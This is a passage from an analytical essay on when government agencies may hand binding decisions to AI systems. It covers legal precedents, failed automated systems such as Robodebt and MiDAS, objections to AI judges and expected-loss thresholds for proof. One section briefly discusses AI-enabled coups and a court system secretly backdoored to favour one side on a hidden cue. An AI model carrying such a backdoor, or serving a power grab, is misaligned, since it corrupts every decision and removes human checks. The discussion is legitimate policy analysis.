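Judges are reluctant to tell agencies how to do technical work. In *State Farm* itself, drivers with automatic belts had used them more than twice as often as drivers with ordinary belts, but the regulator doubted that the result would hold for the general public. White left that question to the regulator's expertise. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the Supreme Court said that judges should defer most when an agency makes scientific predictions within its field. *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021) is an even more direct problem for Ho and colleagues, because the Court held that the APA places no general duty on agencies to conduct or commission their own empirical studies. *Loper Bright* (2024) ended deference to agencies on the meaning of ambiguous statutes, but not on technical facts.

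Ho and colleagues concede that no existing law explicitly requires evaluation. They also take seriously the complaint that it is unfair to test AI when agencies have rarely tested their officials. In a Missouri food-benefits case, an understaffed agency was wrongly denying benefits without automation, because people could not get through for required interviews. They would therefore exempt small pilots with good fallback arrangements, and would let agencies measure their officials' performance while the AI is already in use.

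That concession makes sense for a chatbot or a tool that advises officials, but it is harder to accept for binding refusals, because claimants could be wrongly refused while the agency finds out whether the system works. Based on existing cases, an American court is unlikely to order a particular study. It is more likely to overturn a decision if the agency ignored or contradicted the evidence it had, or gave no coherent explanation. A mediocre evaluation might well survive in court if the agency explains it honestly, so an agency that wants to protect claimants should evaluate the system more rigorously than the law requires.

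### Four systems that took effect without proof

Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to look for discrepancies in claimants' records and find people guilty of fraud. Ho and colleagues report nearly 40,000 accusations and an error rate of 93%. That rate comes from a state review of about 22,000 findings made without human involvement, and is the share of accusations that were wrong, not of all claims. The agency seized tax refunds and wages. Status reports had warned that MiDAS couldn't read large amounts of data carried over from the old system, and the state auditor found that the agency had not fully analysed and validated its data.

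Michigan's claimants had mixed results in court. In the federal case, the court refused to let the claimants sue as a class, and only four plaintiffs remained. In 2023 the appeals court held that the agency's supervisors were immune because they had not violated clearly established law. The litigation depended largely on the wording and timing of notices, not on whether anyone had tested the system. In the state case, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that claimants could seek damages from the state for due process violations, and the state settled for $20 million.

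Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported while on benefits. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and was unemployed in the second would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, and therefore to have hidden income while claiming benefits. People then had to disprove the resulting debt, sometimes with payslips that were years old. The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

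Comparing a few hundred averaged incomes with real payslips would have exposed the problem. The government also lacked a legal basis, and officials had received internal advice in 2014 that the method might be unlawful. The government conceded in a 2019 court case that averaging alone could not establish a debt, and a royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

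In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm to assign disabled and elderly people on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, to one of 23 groups that largely determined their weekly hours of help at home. Nurses had previously set the hours using their own judgment. One woman with cerebral palsy went from 56 hours a week to 32. The state had no overall error rate, but the litigation revealed that the software mishandled cerebral palsy, mostly to the disadvantage of people with the condition. In 2018 a state judge invalidated the rule because the government had not given the public proper notice of the new method, so no court had to decide how accurate the algorithm was.

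Houston's school district used a private company's scores to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and it could dismiss teachers for low scores. The company treated its formula as a trade secret. The district did not check the scores, and the teachers' expert could not reproduce them, so no error rate existed. In 2017 a federal judge allowed the teachers' due process claim to go to trial because they had no meaningful way to find mistakes in their scores. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

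School boards and officials still had formal roles in some of these decisions, and none of the four systems was a modern language model. The systems' failures were also much larger than a careful agency would expect from a system it had tested. These cases are better evidence of what happens when nobody checks a system than of how accurate current AI is.

### Australia's aged-care tool

Since November 2025, assessors in Australia have entered details of an older person's health and circumstances into the Integrated Assessment Tool, which uses them to assign one of eight levels of funding for care at home. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* describes the tool's algorithm as rules-based, so it is not AI in the sense of a system that learns from data. But its outputs bind people, and it raises the same questions about evidence as an AI system would.

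The government has given different accounts of who decides funding levels. An internal email from October 2025, included in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), states that human delegates would in practice make these decisions using the information recorded in the tool. The department's *Statement on automated administrative actions* (2025), published the following month, describes the decisions as automated.

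Assessors generally can't change the result even if they think it is clinically wrong, though Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* mentions an exception for a small set of predefined circumstances. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that the government had decided to remove the power to override before its 2024–25 budget.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found in October 2026 that the department had administered the system unreasonably. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the department defended the tool by citing 22,000 live trials of its questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. The Ombudsman replied that the trials had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Critics such as Liao go further,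 saying nobody trialled the tool before its launch. Both accounts may be true, since testing the questions doesn't show whether the algorithm turns the answers into the right level of care.

The Ombudsman did not measure how often the tool was wrong. Liao reports that reviews upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, or 59%. This rate is nearly identical to the highest reversal rate in *Mathews* and has the same weakness: people who ask for a review are more likely than others to have received a wrong decision. Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* identifies the missing evidence as a study of how well these assessments predict the services people use and how those people fare.

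Legislation has been slow. The Robodebt royal commission recommended a legal framework for automated decisions in 2023. In July 2026, iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported that the Attorney-General would lead work on regulation. Independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a separate bill in September. The bill would require agencies to assess risks and explain automated decisions, according to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). It was still before parliament at its last recorded stage.

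In aged care, HelloCare (2026) describes an opposition bill to restore the human override. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a Senate committee has also called for legislation to do so. The government instead plans a review route for exceptional circumstances from January 2027. An independent review of the tool is due to report in the first half of that year.

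Another Australian case shows that evidence can go out of date even if the software doesn't change. Parliament began requiring officials to consider jobseekers' individual circumstances before cancelling their payments, but the responsible agencies did not update their automated system. The Ombudsman found the resulting cancellations "contrary to law", according to IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands*. Testing the system's accuracy against the old rules would not have revealed the problem.

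### Who has to prove it in practice

People who challenge a decision in court often bear the burden of proof. Canada's immigration department uses a tool called Chinook, which displays applicants' details in a spreadsheet so that officers can process many applications quickly and generate standard wording for refusals. The department describes it as an aid that makes no decisions, but some rejected applicants have argued that it effectively replaced the officer.

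In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), an Iranian applicant for a work permit argued in the Federal Court that AI had decided the application. The judge accepted that AI had helped to assemble material for the decision, but found on the evidence that an officer had made the decision. The court would review whether it was reasonable on the record, regardless of any use of AI. Other applicants have failed because they similarly could not show that the Chinook software had decided their cases.

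This approach is sensible if the written reasons are specific enough to reveal a mistake, but less so if they are standard phrases that would fit hundreds of applicants. The applicant then has to prove what happened inside a government office, while the department holds almost all the evidence. The department has said it does not keep the working spreadsheets. If nobody recorded how long an officer spent on a file, an applicant can hardly show that it was 20 seconds.

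Houston's teachers faced the same difficulty with a secret formula, and Michigan's claimants learned how MiDAS worked mainly through litigation. A legislature could shift the burden by requiring the agency to produce its evaluation whenever someone challenges an automated decision, and by letting the challenger win if the agency has none. Until then, an agency can voluntarily assemble the evidence before it transfers any authority.

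### What the file should contain on the day of the decision

No court has required everything on this list, but each item would have exposed a weakness in at least one of the systems above or answered a question courts ask.

- **The power being transferred.** The type of decision, the degree of authority, the legal provision that permits it, and a lawyer's dated confirmation that the system applies the current rules.
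- **The exact system.** Its version, instructions, data sources and supplier, and the names of those who can change it.
- **Error rates for the system and its comparator.** Wrongful denials and wrongful grants, listed separately, measured against the same reference standard and broken down by group, with sample sizes and confidence intervals.
- **The harm from mistakes.** What a claimant loses, how long a correction takes and how many people are likely never to appeal.
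- **The safeguards.** How many errors each one catches in tests, and what it costs.
- **The alternatives.** At least the existing process, officials with AI advice, and automatic grants with human refusals, with the reasons for rejecting each.
- **The unfavourable evidence.** Failed tests, staff objections, known gaps in the data, and why the agency is acting now instead of collecting more evidence.
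- **A way to reconstruct any individual decision.** The inputs, output, stated reasons and any human involvement, including how long it lasted, in a form that the claimant's own expert can check.
- **A signature.** The name of the official who approved the transfer, the date, and the results that would make that official reverse it.

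## Deciding which decisions stay with people whatever the tests show

Suppose the benefits agency's complete file shows that the AI system makes fewer wrongful denials and fewer wrongful grants than the agency's officials. Many legal scholars would still object to letting the system decide certain cases, for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. If they are right about a type of decision, no test result could justify transferring it to the system, and the agency would waste money on testing. The agency should therefore settle which decisions could be transferred before it asks how strong the proof must be.

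### The case for judging only the output

Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, argued that if an AI system reliably writes opinions we find sound, we should accept it as a judge, however it produces them. He proposed a test named after John Henry, the folk hero who raced a steam drill. A program and, say, ten average human performers do the same tasks, and a panel of experts grades the results without knowing which came from the program. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average person it would replace. For a seat on the Supreme Court, the comparison is with the average serious candidate, usually a respected appeal judge.

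The panel, perhaps of retired judges, would grade legal opinions by whether they persuade. Volokh chose persuasion because lawyers often disagree about which answer is correct, but each panel member can say whether an opinion convinced them. To test findings of fact, he proposed that the contestants watch recorded testimony from cases in which the organisers know the truth, for example because decisive evidence came to light later.

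An AI system that passed could be promoted, much as a law firm makes an associate a partner once the partners no longer need to check every draft. Volokh thought this would reduce the influence of judges' friendships, ambitions and prejudices. An AI judge could have prejudices of its own, but testers could give it the same case twice, changing only a witness's race, and compare the results, which nobody can reliably do with a human judge.

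No program could produce such opinions when Volokh wrote, but language models now can, so an institution could run the test. The test is vulnerable to persuasion, however. Volokh trusted retired judges to resist manipulation, but a panel that reads only the opinion can't tell what material in the file the opinion left out, and a system trained to persuade might be good at leaving things out. The benefits agency could avoid this problem by scoring the system against its reference standard instead, but the objections that follow would remain even if the measurement were perfect.

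### Being judged by someone who could be in your place

A judge who sends people to prison can also be sent to prison. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson call this role-reversibility, and argue that it matters morally whether those who judge are vulnerable to judgment. An AI system can't lose its home or its liberty. *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023) argues that this is a reason to keep some judgments human even if machines become better "in every utilitarian sense". It adds that role-reversibility makes mercy possible, that a humane legal system needs mercy, and that mercy can't be automated even in principle.

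In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies that role-reversibility is valuable because of what it achieves, and that a system with AI judges might achieve the same things by other means. If, for example, the point is to make judges take care over other people's lives, testing and public oversight might do this too. On mercy, Volokh would ask the panel which sentences are the most compassionate, and let the AI system do the sentencing if the panel chose its answers. On this view, we want compassionate judgments, and it doesn't matter whether the judge feels anything.

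If mercy is something one person shows another, the same words from a machine would be a different act, and Henderson and Brennan-Marquez have a good answer to Volokh. But their objection applies only where the decision-maker has room to be merciful. An official who checks whether a claimant's income is below a fixed limit cannot lawfully overlook an extra $50. Decision-makers are also often unlikely to trade places with the people they judge, since few judges will ever be charged with burglary. The objection is strongest for criminal punishment, where the state condemns someone and a judge can choose to be lenient.

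### Being heard and given reasons

*The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (Tasioulas, 2024) begins with a passage from Plato that compares two doctors. One only issues prescriptions, while the other talks to the patient, explains the illness and prescribes only once the patient agrees. Plato's speakers prefer the second doctor even if both cure the patient. Similarly, a correct refusal might still wrong a claimant if nobody listened to them or told them why.

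Reasons also have a practical use, because people need them to contest a decision. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and Van Domselaar, 2025) bases litigants' rights to an explanation on the value of being able to contest decisions. An agency can provide some of that ability with software, for example by letting claimants answer the evidence against them before the system decides.

Some scholars think this isn't enough. In *Generative AI, Explainability, and Score-Based Natural Language Processing in Benefits Administration*, Pasquale and Malgieri imagine a system that scores disability claims by how closely they resemble successful past claims. A claimant needs 100 points, and a note that they can walk subtracts 50 unless other words show that they need a walking frame. A language model then writes an opinion defending the result. They object that the opinion would imitate a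 justification, because the score decided the claim. In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024), Ebrahimi Afrouzi rejects the argument from role-reversibility but objects more broadly that even a perfect prediction of a good judge's decision would rest on correlations in legal texts, not on the legal reasons for the decision.

Volokh replies that people often don't know why they reached a judgment either, and that their explanations also come afterwards. This is a fair point about individual honesty, but claimants still need grounds they can dispute. The objection is therefore serious for refusals and much weaker for grants. Pasquale and Malgieri themselves would drop the demand for written justification when software picks out the neediest and most deserving claims. The US Social Security Administration already uses text-matching to find applicants with certain grave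 diagnoses, such as an aggressive brain cancer, and speeds up their claims. Of about 1.04 million disabled workers who first applied in 1998, 36% succeeded initially and 59% eventually. More than 200,000 people therefore waited for money they were later found to be owed, and few of them would have minded getting it sooner without an explanation.

### Changing what people expect from the law

The objections so far concern the person being judged, but Re and Solow-Niederman (2019), in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, worry about the legal system as a whole. They distinguish "equitable justice", in which a judge uses moral discretion in the particular case, from "codified justice", which applies standard rules uniformly. AI makes codified justice cheaper and gives it an appearance of impartiality. As courts and the public get used to it, they may value consistency more and discretion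 less, and legislators may rewrite the law to reflect that. For instance, whether a killing is murder can depend on whether the killer had a "malignant heart", and a legislature might replace that moral question with something easier for software to measure.

In football, for example, video evidence generally settles whether a goal was scored but is only advisory on penalties and sending-off, according to the article's review in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship. Penalty and sending-off decisions have traditionally depended on the referee's sense of fairness, and the reviewer suggests that video may gradually turn them into technical questions too.

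Keeping a person involved may not prevent this. *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In* (Crootof, 2019) extends the concern to courts in which people and AI systems share the work. Solove and Matsumi (2024) point out that automated decisions tend to favour whatever can be counted, which changes what is being decided. For example, an assessment of whether someone can hold down a job might become an assessment of how far they can walk.

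One main reply is Volokh's suggestion to replace AI judges about every three years and let a new panel choose their successors, so that the law could keep up with public values. The other is to welcome the change. Kieffaber (2026), in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, imagines a country in which people write the laws and a state language model called Judge.AI applies them and tells citizens in advance whether their plans are legal. Kieffaber argues that textualists, who believe judges should follow the wording of a statute, have to approve of this arrangement. Paar (2026) thinks judging and AI are structurally incompatible, and that no amount of improvement will make AI "good enough" unless societies first rethink what courts are for.

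Kieffaber and Paar disagree about the purpose of judges, and error rates can't resolve that disagreement. A test of one system would also miss the effects that Re and Solow-Niederman fear, because these would develop over years and across many courts. But codified justice long predates AI. American disability law already uses grids of age, education and work experience to decide many claims, so automating those grids would change the law's values less than automating criminal trials or appeals.

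### Officials who can refuse, and officials who can answer

In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general resigned instead, and his deputy also refused. A third official carried out the order, but the refusals helped turn Congress and the public against Nixon. Governments have usually needed many people to carry out an unlawful policy, and some of them refuse, delay or tell a journalist. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that replacing such people with AI systems would remove an important check on leaders who want to seize power.

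Officials do not always refuse to carry out unlawful policies. Robodebt ran for years despite the legal warning that officials had received. AI systems could also be more law-abiding than people. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes that developers design AI agents to refuse illegal orders. But whoever controls the software might be able to remove that refusal. Volokh, who considers hacking one of the most serious practical problems for AI judges, describes a court whose software someone has secretly altered to favour one side whenever a particular cue appears. Such a change could corrupt every case the system decides, rather than only the cases heard by one bribed judge.

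If a minister wanted a benefits agency to stop payments in a district that had voted for the opposition, hundreds of officials would currently have to cooperate. If an AI system made the decisions, one changed instruction might be enough. The agency could require several people to approve any change to the system's instructions and publish a record of each one, but these safeguards would be a poor substitute for human judgment when the order is to detain or deport people.

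People also want somebody to answer for a decision that harms them. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that requiring an official's sign-off for this purpose often makes accountability worse. People are bad at catching algorithms' mistakes, so the sign-off makes a faulty system seem legitimate and lets the agency and its supplier avoid blame. Green would require agencies to justify using the algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public reviews the plan.

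That would give the public someone to hold responsible for choosing the system, but it would not give a claimant someone who had considered their case and could defend the result. An apology, a refund and a quick correction may be enough for a mistaken fee or a late licence, but they are not enough for a wrongful imprisonment.

### A right to a well-calibrated decision

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, considers whether such concerns justify a general right to have a person decide. He examines four grounds: overall accuracy, the individual's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the quality of the reasoning, and harmful effects on society. He concludes that none justifies a general right. He also points out that people are involved in every machine decision, because they design the system and choose its data. The question is therefore whether they should be involved early,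 when they build the system, or late, when it decides a particular case.

Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human decision. In statistics, a system is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match what happens. For example, about 80% of the claims it rates as 80% likely to be valid turn out to be valid. Huq's right is broader and includes due process, privacy and equal treatment. As The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* explains, he thinks that the remedy for a flawed machine is usually a better machine, and that a person's decision might be no improvement.

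Huq's right would also change how courts correct mistakes. Human review of individual complaints can add errors when people challenge accurate decisions. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives the example of wealthy parents who persuade human reviewers to raise their children's low but accurate exam grades. A court enforcing the right would look at the system's overall performance. This would help claimants who never appeal, though someone with an unusual case might find little comfort in the system's average reliability.

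Huq would exclude machines from decisions for which there is nothing suitable to predict and from those that involve ethical or morally charged judgments. He considered machines feasible for high-volume work with plenty of past data, such as welfare claims and the predictions used in bail and sentencing, but not for many of the questions that go to trial. Language models can follow written rules without thousands of past examples, so they have since weakened the technical limits he described, but not the moral ones.

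### What people think is fair

In two experiments reported in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2023), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia asked members of the public to read about legal proceedings and rate their fairness. The researchers varied whether the judge was a person or an AI system, whether the party had a hearing, and whether the decision was easy to interpret. Participants rated the human judges as fairer on the whole, a difference the researchers called the "human-AI fairness gap". Lat's *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)* discusses this gap as one of the difficulties of replacing judges.

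Hearings and interpretable decisions narrowed the gap. An AI judge that offered both seemed to participants about as fair as a human judge who offered neither. Their preference for human judges also seemed to come mainly from beliefs that a human would be more accurate and thorough, and less from doubts about whether an AI judge could understand a party's point of view. This weakens the argument from public opinion for role-reversibility, since beliefs about accuracy could change as people learn how well a system performs.

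Such experiments can help an agency predict whether people will accept a system, and which features would make it more acceptable. They are weaker evidence about people who have lost a case, because the participants had nothing at stake. They also can't show that a procedure is legitimate, since a system that wrongly refused thousands of people could still get high ratings if it was courteous. The public can also reject a system that works. In 2018, according to Huq, Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and stopped using a highly effective program for finding defective water pipes, and the people who took over found far fewer of them.

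Public opinion can also shift quickly. Volokh cites polls in which American approval of in vitro fertilisation rose from 26% in 1969 to 60% in 1978, the year the first baby conceived that way was born. But he accepts that public rejection, even if irrational, may be reason enough not to use AI judges, because courts depend on public acceptance. An agency should treat public opposition as a reason to wait or redesign the procedure, but should not take public approval as permission to proceed.

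### Sorting the decisions

Even Volokh and Huq, who are among the least worried by automation, leave some questions to people. Volokh suggests that an all-human council could review the most controversial constitutional rulings, which would still leave an AI chief justice with about 90% of the job. The practical disagreement is therefore about which questions people should keep.

*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes three considerations for judging rules derived from data: how far the rule accounts for the individual, how uncertain it is, and how much harm it could do. For legal decisions, consent matters too. Volokh saw arbitration as a good place to try AI judges because the parties can choose it, and suggested that business and consumer groups could first agree on test cases. But consent is much less convincing when a customer clicks "accept" or a claimant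 needs money for rent than when two companies negotiate a contract.

The table applies these considerations to several decisions. The last column gives the most authority an AI system should have even if its test results are excellent. Some places will allow less, since the law may forbid automating discretionary decisions.

| Decision | Objections beyond accuracy | Most authority for the AI system |
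|---|---|---|
| Granting a benefit under a fixed income limit | Weak: no discretion, and the claimant loses nothing | Decides, with later checks |
| Refusing a benefit under the same limit | Fairly weak if the claimant gets reasons, a prompt human appeal and payment in the meantime | Decides subject to appeal |
| A contract dispute between companies that both chose an AI arbitrator | Weak: real consent, and mostly money at stake | Decides subject to appeal, or finally if the law allows |
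| Refusing a disability benefit because the claimant could work | Substantial: individual judgment, and hardship that back pay may not repair | Recommends |
| Finding that a claimant committed fraud | Strong: the state blames and may punish someone | Recommends |
| Imprisoning, detaining or deporting someone | Strong: mercy, accountability and the ability to refuse an unlawful order all matter | Prepares summaries, or supplies a prediction for a judge to weigh |
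| Deciding where a child will live | Strong: contested values, and lost years that nobody can return | Prepares summaries |
| Settling a new question of law | Strong: the answer binds other people and shapes the law's values | Researches and drafts arguments |

The middle rows are the most debatable. Someone persuaded by Huq might let an AI system refuse disability claims if it were much more accurate than officials, because wrongful refusals by people cause hardship too. Someone persuaded by Pasquale and Malgieri would object even to automated refusals under an income limit unless the stated grounds were the actual basis for the decision. There is already some legal support for leaving prison sentences to people. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a risk score may not be the determining factor in deciding whether an offender can be safely supervised in the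 community.

A single claim can also move from one row to another. A routine income check might turn on whether money from an online fundraising appeal counts as income, and there may be no court decision on that question. If the AI system answered it, it would in effect make a rule for every later claimant in the same position. The agency should instruct the system to pass such claims to an official, but shouldn't rely on it to recognise all of them. Claimants and their advisers should also be able to ask for a person to decide, by identifying the question they believe is new.

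## Setting the standard of proof

Some decisions may be given to an AI system if it is good enough. The benefits agency still has to decide how sure it must be that a system meets that standard. It will never be certain, so it might reject a system that would have treated claimants better than its officials do, or adopt one that treats them worse. How strong the evidence should be depends on how bad each mistake would be.

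### The basic rule

A transfer is justified if the AI system would decide better than the comparator. Let p be the probability that this is true, given the evidence. Let G be the gain from a justified transfer and L the loss from a mistaken one, both compared with leaving the decisions to officials. The agency should transfer authority only if the expected gain exceeds the expected loss:

p × G > (1 − p) × L

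Rearranging gives the threshold:

p > L / (L + G)

The agency needs a probability above 50% if the loss (L) equals the gain (G), above 90% if L is nine times G, and above 99% if L is 99 times G.

The law professor John Kaplan derived the same kind of threshold for criminal trials in 1968. The English jurist William Blackstone had written that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a jury should convict only when the probability of guilt exceeds 10/11, or about 91%.

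Nobody can measure L and G exactly, but even a rough estimate of their ratio helps. An official who wants to be 99% sure has to explain why a mistaken transfer would do 99 times as much harm as a justified one would do good.

### Weighing wrongful denials against wrongful grants

To say which decision-maker is better, the agency has to compare different kinds of error. Suppose its tests give the results below. As before, all the agency's figures are assumptions.

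| Errors per 100 claims | Officials | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful denials | 8 | 5 |
| Wrongful grants | 6 | 9 |
| Total | 14 | 14 |
| Weighted total if a wrongful denial counts three times as much | 30 | 24 |
| Weighted total if a wrongful grant counts twice as much | 20 | 23 |

Suppose officials make 8 wrongful denials and 6 wrongful grants, while an AI system makes 5 wrongful denials and 9 wrongful grants on the same cases. Both make 14 errors. If a wrongful denial counts three times as much as a wrongful grant, the officials score 3 × 8 + 6 = 30 and the system scores 3 × 5 + 9 = 24, so the system is better. If a wrongful grant counts twice as much as a wrongful denial, the officials score 8 + 2 × 6 = 20 and the system scores 5 + 2 × 9 = 23, so the system is worse.

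With these figures, the AI system makes three fewer wrongful denials and three more wrongful grants, so it is better if a wrongful denial is worse than a wrongful grant. If it wrongly granted 12 claims instead of 9, it would be better only if a wrongful denial were more than twice as bad as a wrongful grant.

A wrongful denial may leave someone unable to pay for food, while a wrongful grant costs taxpayers money and may weaken public support for the benefit. People disagree about how to weigh these harms, and no test can settle the disagreement. The choice belongs to legislators or ministers who answer to the public, not to the engineers who run the tests. Sometimes the law already contains part of the answer. In American veterans' benefits, for example, the claimant wins if the evidence is evenly balanced, which implies that a wrongful denial is worse, though not by how much.

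The agency should publish the weights before it tests the system. Otherwise, someone who has seen the results could choose weights that favour the outcome they want.

### What raises the loss

Suppose the agency adopts the three-to-one weighting, so that one point represents the harm of one wrongful grant. The AI system would reduce harm by 6 points per 100 claims, or 6,000 points a year. But if the tests missed a fault and the system wrongly denied 12 claims in every 100, it would score 45, 15 points worse than the officials, and would add 15,000 points of harm a year. The threshold would be 15,000 / 21,000, or about 71%.

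That calculation treats every wrongful denial as equally harmful. If 200 of the people wrongly refused because of the fault lost their homes, and each loss added 100 points, L would rise to 35,000 and the threshold to about 85%. Switching the system off would prevent further mistakes but would not restore those homes. The agency should therefore estimate severe errors separately, since a small number of them can outweigh thousands of ordinary ones.

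The threshold also depends on how long a fault lasts. If random checks found the fault after two months, and the harm were only the ordinary kind, L would fall from 15,000 to 2,500 and the threshold to about 29%. An agency can rely on the lower threshold only if it has shown that its checks would find such a fault and that it could quickly return the work to officials.

A large number of claims changes the threshold if it produces more mistakes than can be promptly corrected. For example, an appeals tribunal that can hear 2,000 cases a year can't promptly correct 12,000 wrongful denials. Volume alone does not change the threshold, because it increases the gain and the loss in the same proportion. High volume also makes better evidence worth paying for, because the agency will apply the findings to so many claims.

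Officials make different mistakes, whereas an AI system may repeat the same one everywhere. Suppose 200 officials each decide 500 claims a year, and a particular rule matters in 4% of claims. An official who misapplies the rule gets about 20 claims wrong. An AI system that decides all 100,000 claims and misapplies the rule gets about 4,000 wrong, and a claimant who applies again is likely to get the same answer. Australia's Robodebt scheme applied one unlawful method to hundreds of thousands of people. A shared mistake can be easier to spot and correct than many separate ones, but only if somebody is looking for it.

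### When waiting does harm

Refusing to transfer authority also affects people. If the AI system is better by 6 points per 100 claims, each month of delay loses 500 points, partly through 250 more wrongful denials.

Delaying an AI system does more harm when the existing service is poor. *The Spectrum of AI Integration* (Martin, Surani and colleagues, 2024) describes how American benefits programmes perform without AI making the decisions. Before the pandemic, states paid 97% of unemployment claims on time, but the rate fell below 60% when applications surged. Nearly half of food benefit refusals in 2022 were wrong or made without proper notice. Tens of thousands of veterans died while waiting for their applications for care to be approved, although that doesn't show how many of them the wait harmed.

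These figures are a strong argument for changing the service, but a weaker one for letting an AI system refuse claims. An agency with a backlog could hire staff, use AI to prepare files, or let the system grant clear cases while officials handle the rest. When the agency weighs the harm of waiting to let the system refuse claims, it should count only the harm those alternatives can't prevent.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that where the law requires people to do what is reasonably practicable, using a cost-effective tool that outperforms them can become an obligation. After two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, for instance, international rules gave a plane's automatic collision warning priority over contrary instructions from air traffic control. A similar duty could one day require a benefits agency to justify keeping its officials.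 But a collision is much easier to recognise than a wrong decision about who deserves support, so it will be harder to show that an AI system decides benefits claims better than officials do.

An agency that isn't sure enough for a full transfer can sometimes do better by running a pilot than by waiting. Suppose it is 60% sure that its system is better, with a possible gain of 6,000 points a year and a possible loss of 15,000. The expected result of a full transfer would be 0.6 × 6,000 − 0.4 × 15,000 = −2,400 points a year. A one-year pilot covering a tenth of the claims would have an expected loss of only 240. If the pilot revealed whether the system was better, the agency could expect to gain 0.6 × 6,000 = 3,600 points in each later year, because it would go ahead only if the system had succeeded. Waiting without collecting evidence would avoid the pilot's expected loss but leave the agency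 as unsure as before.

Martin and colleagues favour pilots because an AI system's performance and failures are hard to predict. But a pilot is a poor choice if even a few mistakes could cause irreversible harm. It is also unnecessary if shadow testing, in which the system's outputs have no effect, would answer the same question. A pilot is most useful for learning what shadow testing can't show, such as whether people wrongly refused manage to appeal.

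### How good the system must be

The threshold determines how sure the agency must be, but not how well the system must perform. An agency could demand strong evidence of a small improvement, or accept weaker evidence of a large one. The table shows four performance standards under the three-to-one weighting.

| Standard | Requirement in the benefits agency | AI system scoring 24 |
|---|---|---|
| As good as the average official | No more than 30 points per 100 claims | Passes |
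| As good as the best officials | No more than 18 points, the score of the best tenth | Fails |
| Clearly better than the average official | No more than 22.5 points, a quarter below the average | Fails |
| A ceiling on severe errors | No more than 50 severe errors a year | The score doesn't settle it |

The best-known defence of the average standard in law is Volokh's test for AI judges, which requires a program to match the average person it would replace. The standard's main attraction is that claimants don't have to wait for an excellent system while ordinary officials make avoidable mistakes. Researchers have studied this trade-off more closely for self-driving cars. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation estimated in 2017 that allowing the cars once they were 10% safer than the average driver would usually save more lives than waiting for them to be nearly perfect.

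The average error rate doesn't show who bears the errors. The AI system wrongly denies 5 claims in every 100, compared with 8 for officials, but an official might have approved some of those 5. Anyone an official would have approved is worse off because of the transfer, and may not be consoled that it helped others. Disabled claimants have a particularly strong complaint if the system consistently assesses their condition incorrectly, as happened to people with cerebral palsy in Arkansas.

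Requiring the system to match the best officials would reduce this problem. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 similarly aims for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, a standard that excludes the drunk and distracted drivers who worsen the average. The argument for holding the system to the best officials' standard is that an agency can copy good software as cheaply as mediocre software, but most claimants don't get one of the best officials now. If the system scores 24 and the best officials score 18, insisting on 18 leaves most people with a service that scores about 30.

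Public opinion seems to favour a clear improvement. In a 2019 study by Peng Liu and colleagues, people wanted self-driving vehicles to be four to five times as safe as human drivers. A margin of improvement can cover the cost of switching and some faults that the tests missed. But if the agency has already included undetected faults in L, it should not demand an extra margin for them.

Aviation regulators use an absolute ceiling. They expect a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. A ceiling prevents an agency from accepting a few ruined lives in exchange for thousands of small improvements. But it can also rule out an AI system that makes fewer severe errors than the officials it would replace. Suppose the officials make 100 severe errors a year and the system would make 70. A ceiling of 50 would leave claimants with the officials'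 100 errors, unless the agency also had to bring the officials below 50.

For grants under a fixed income limit, matching the average official is enough, because a wrongful grant can usually be corrected without leaving anyone destitute in the meantime. For refusals, the agency should require the system to be clearly better than the average official and to make no more severe errors than officials do. No test can prove that two error rates are identical, so to show that a system is "as good as" officials, the agency will also need a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest shortfall it would accept.

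### How far the courts' standards help

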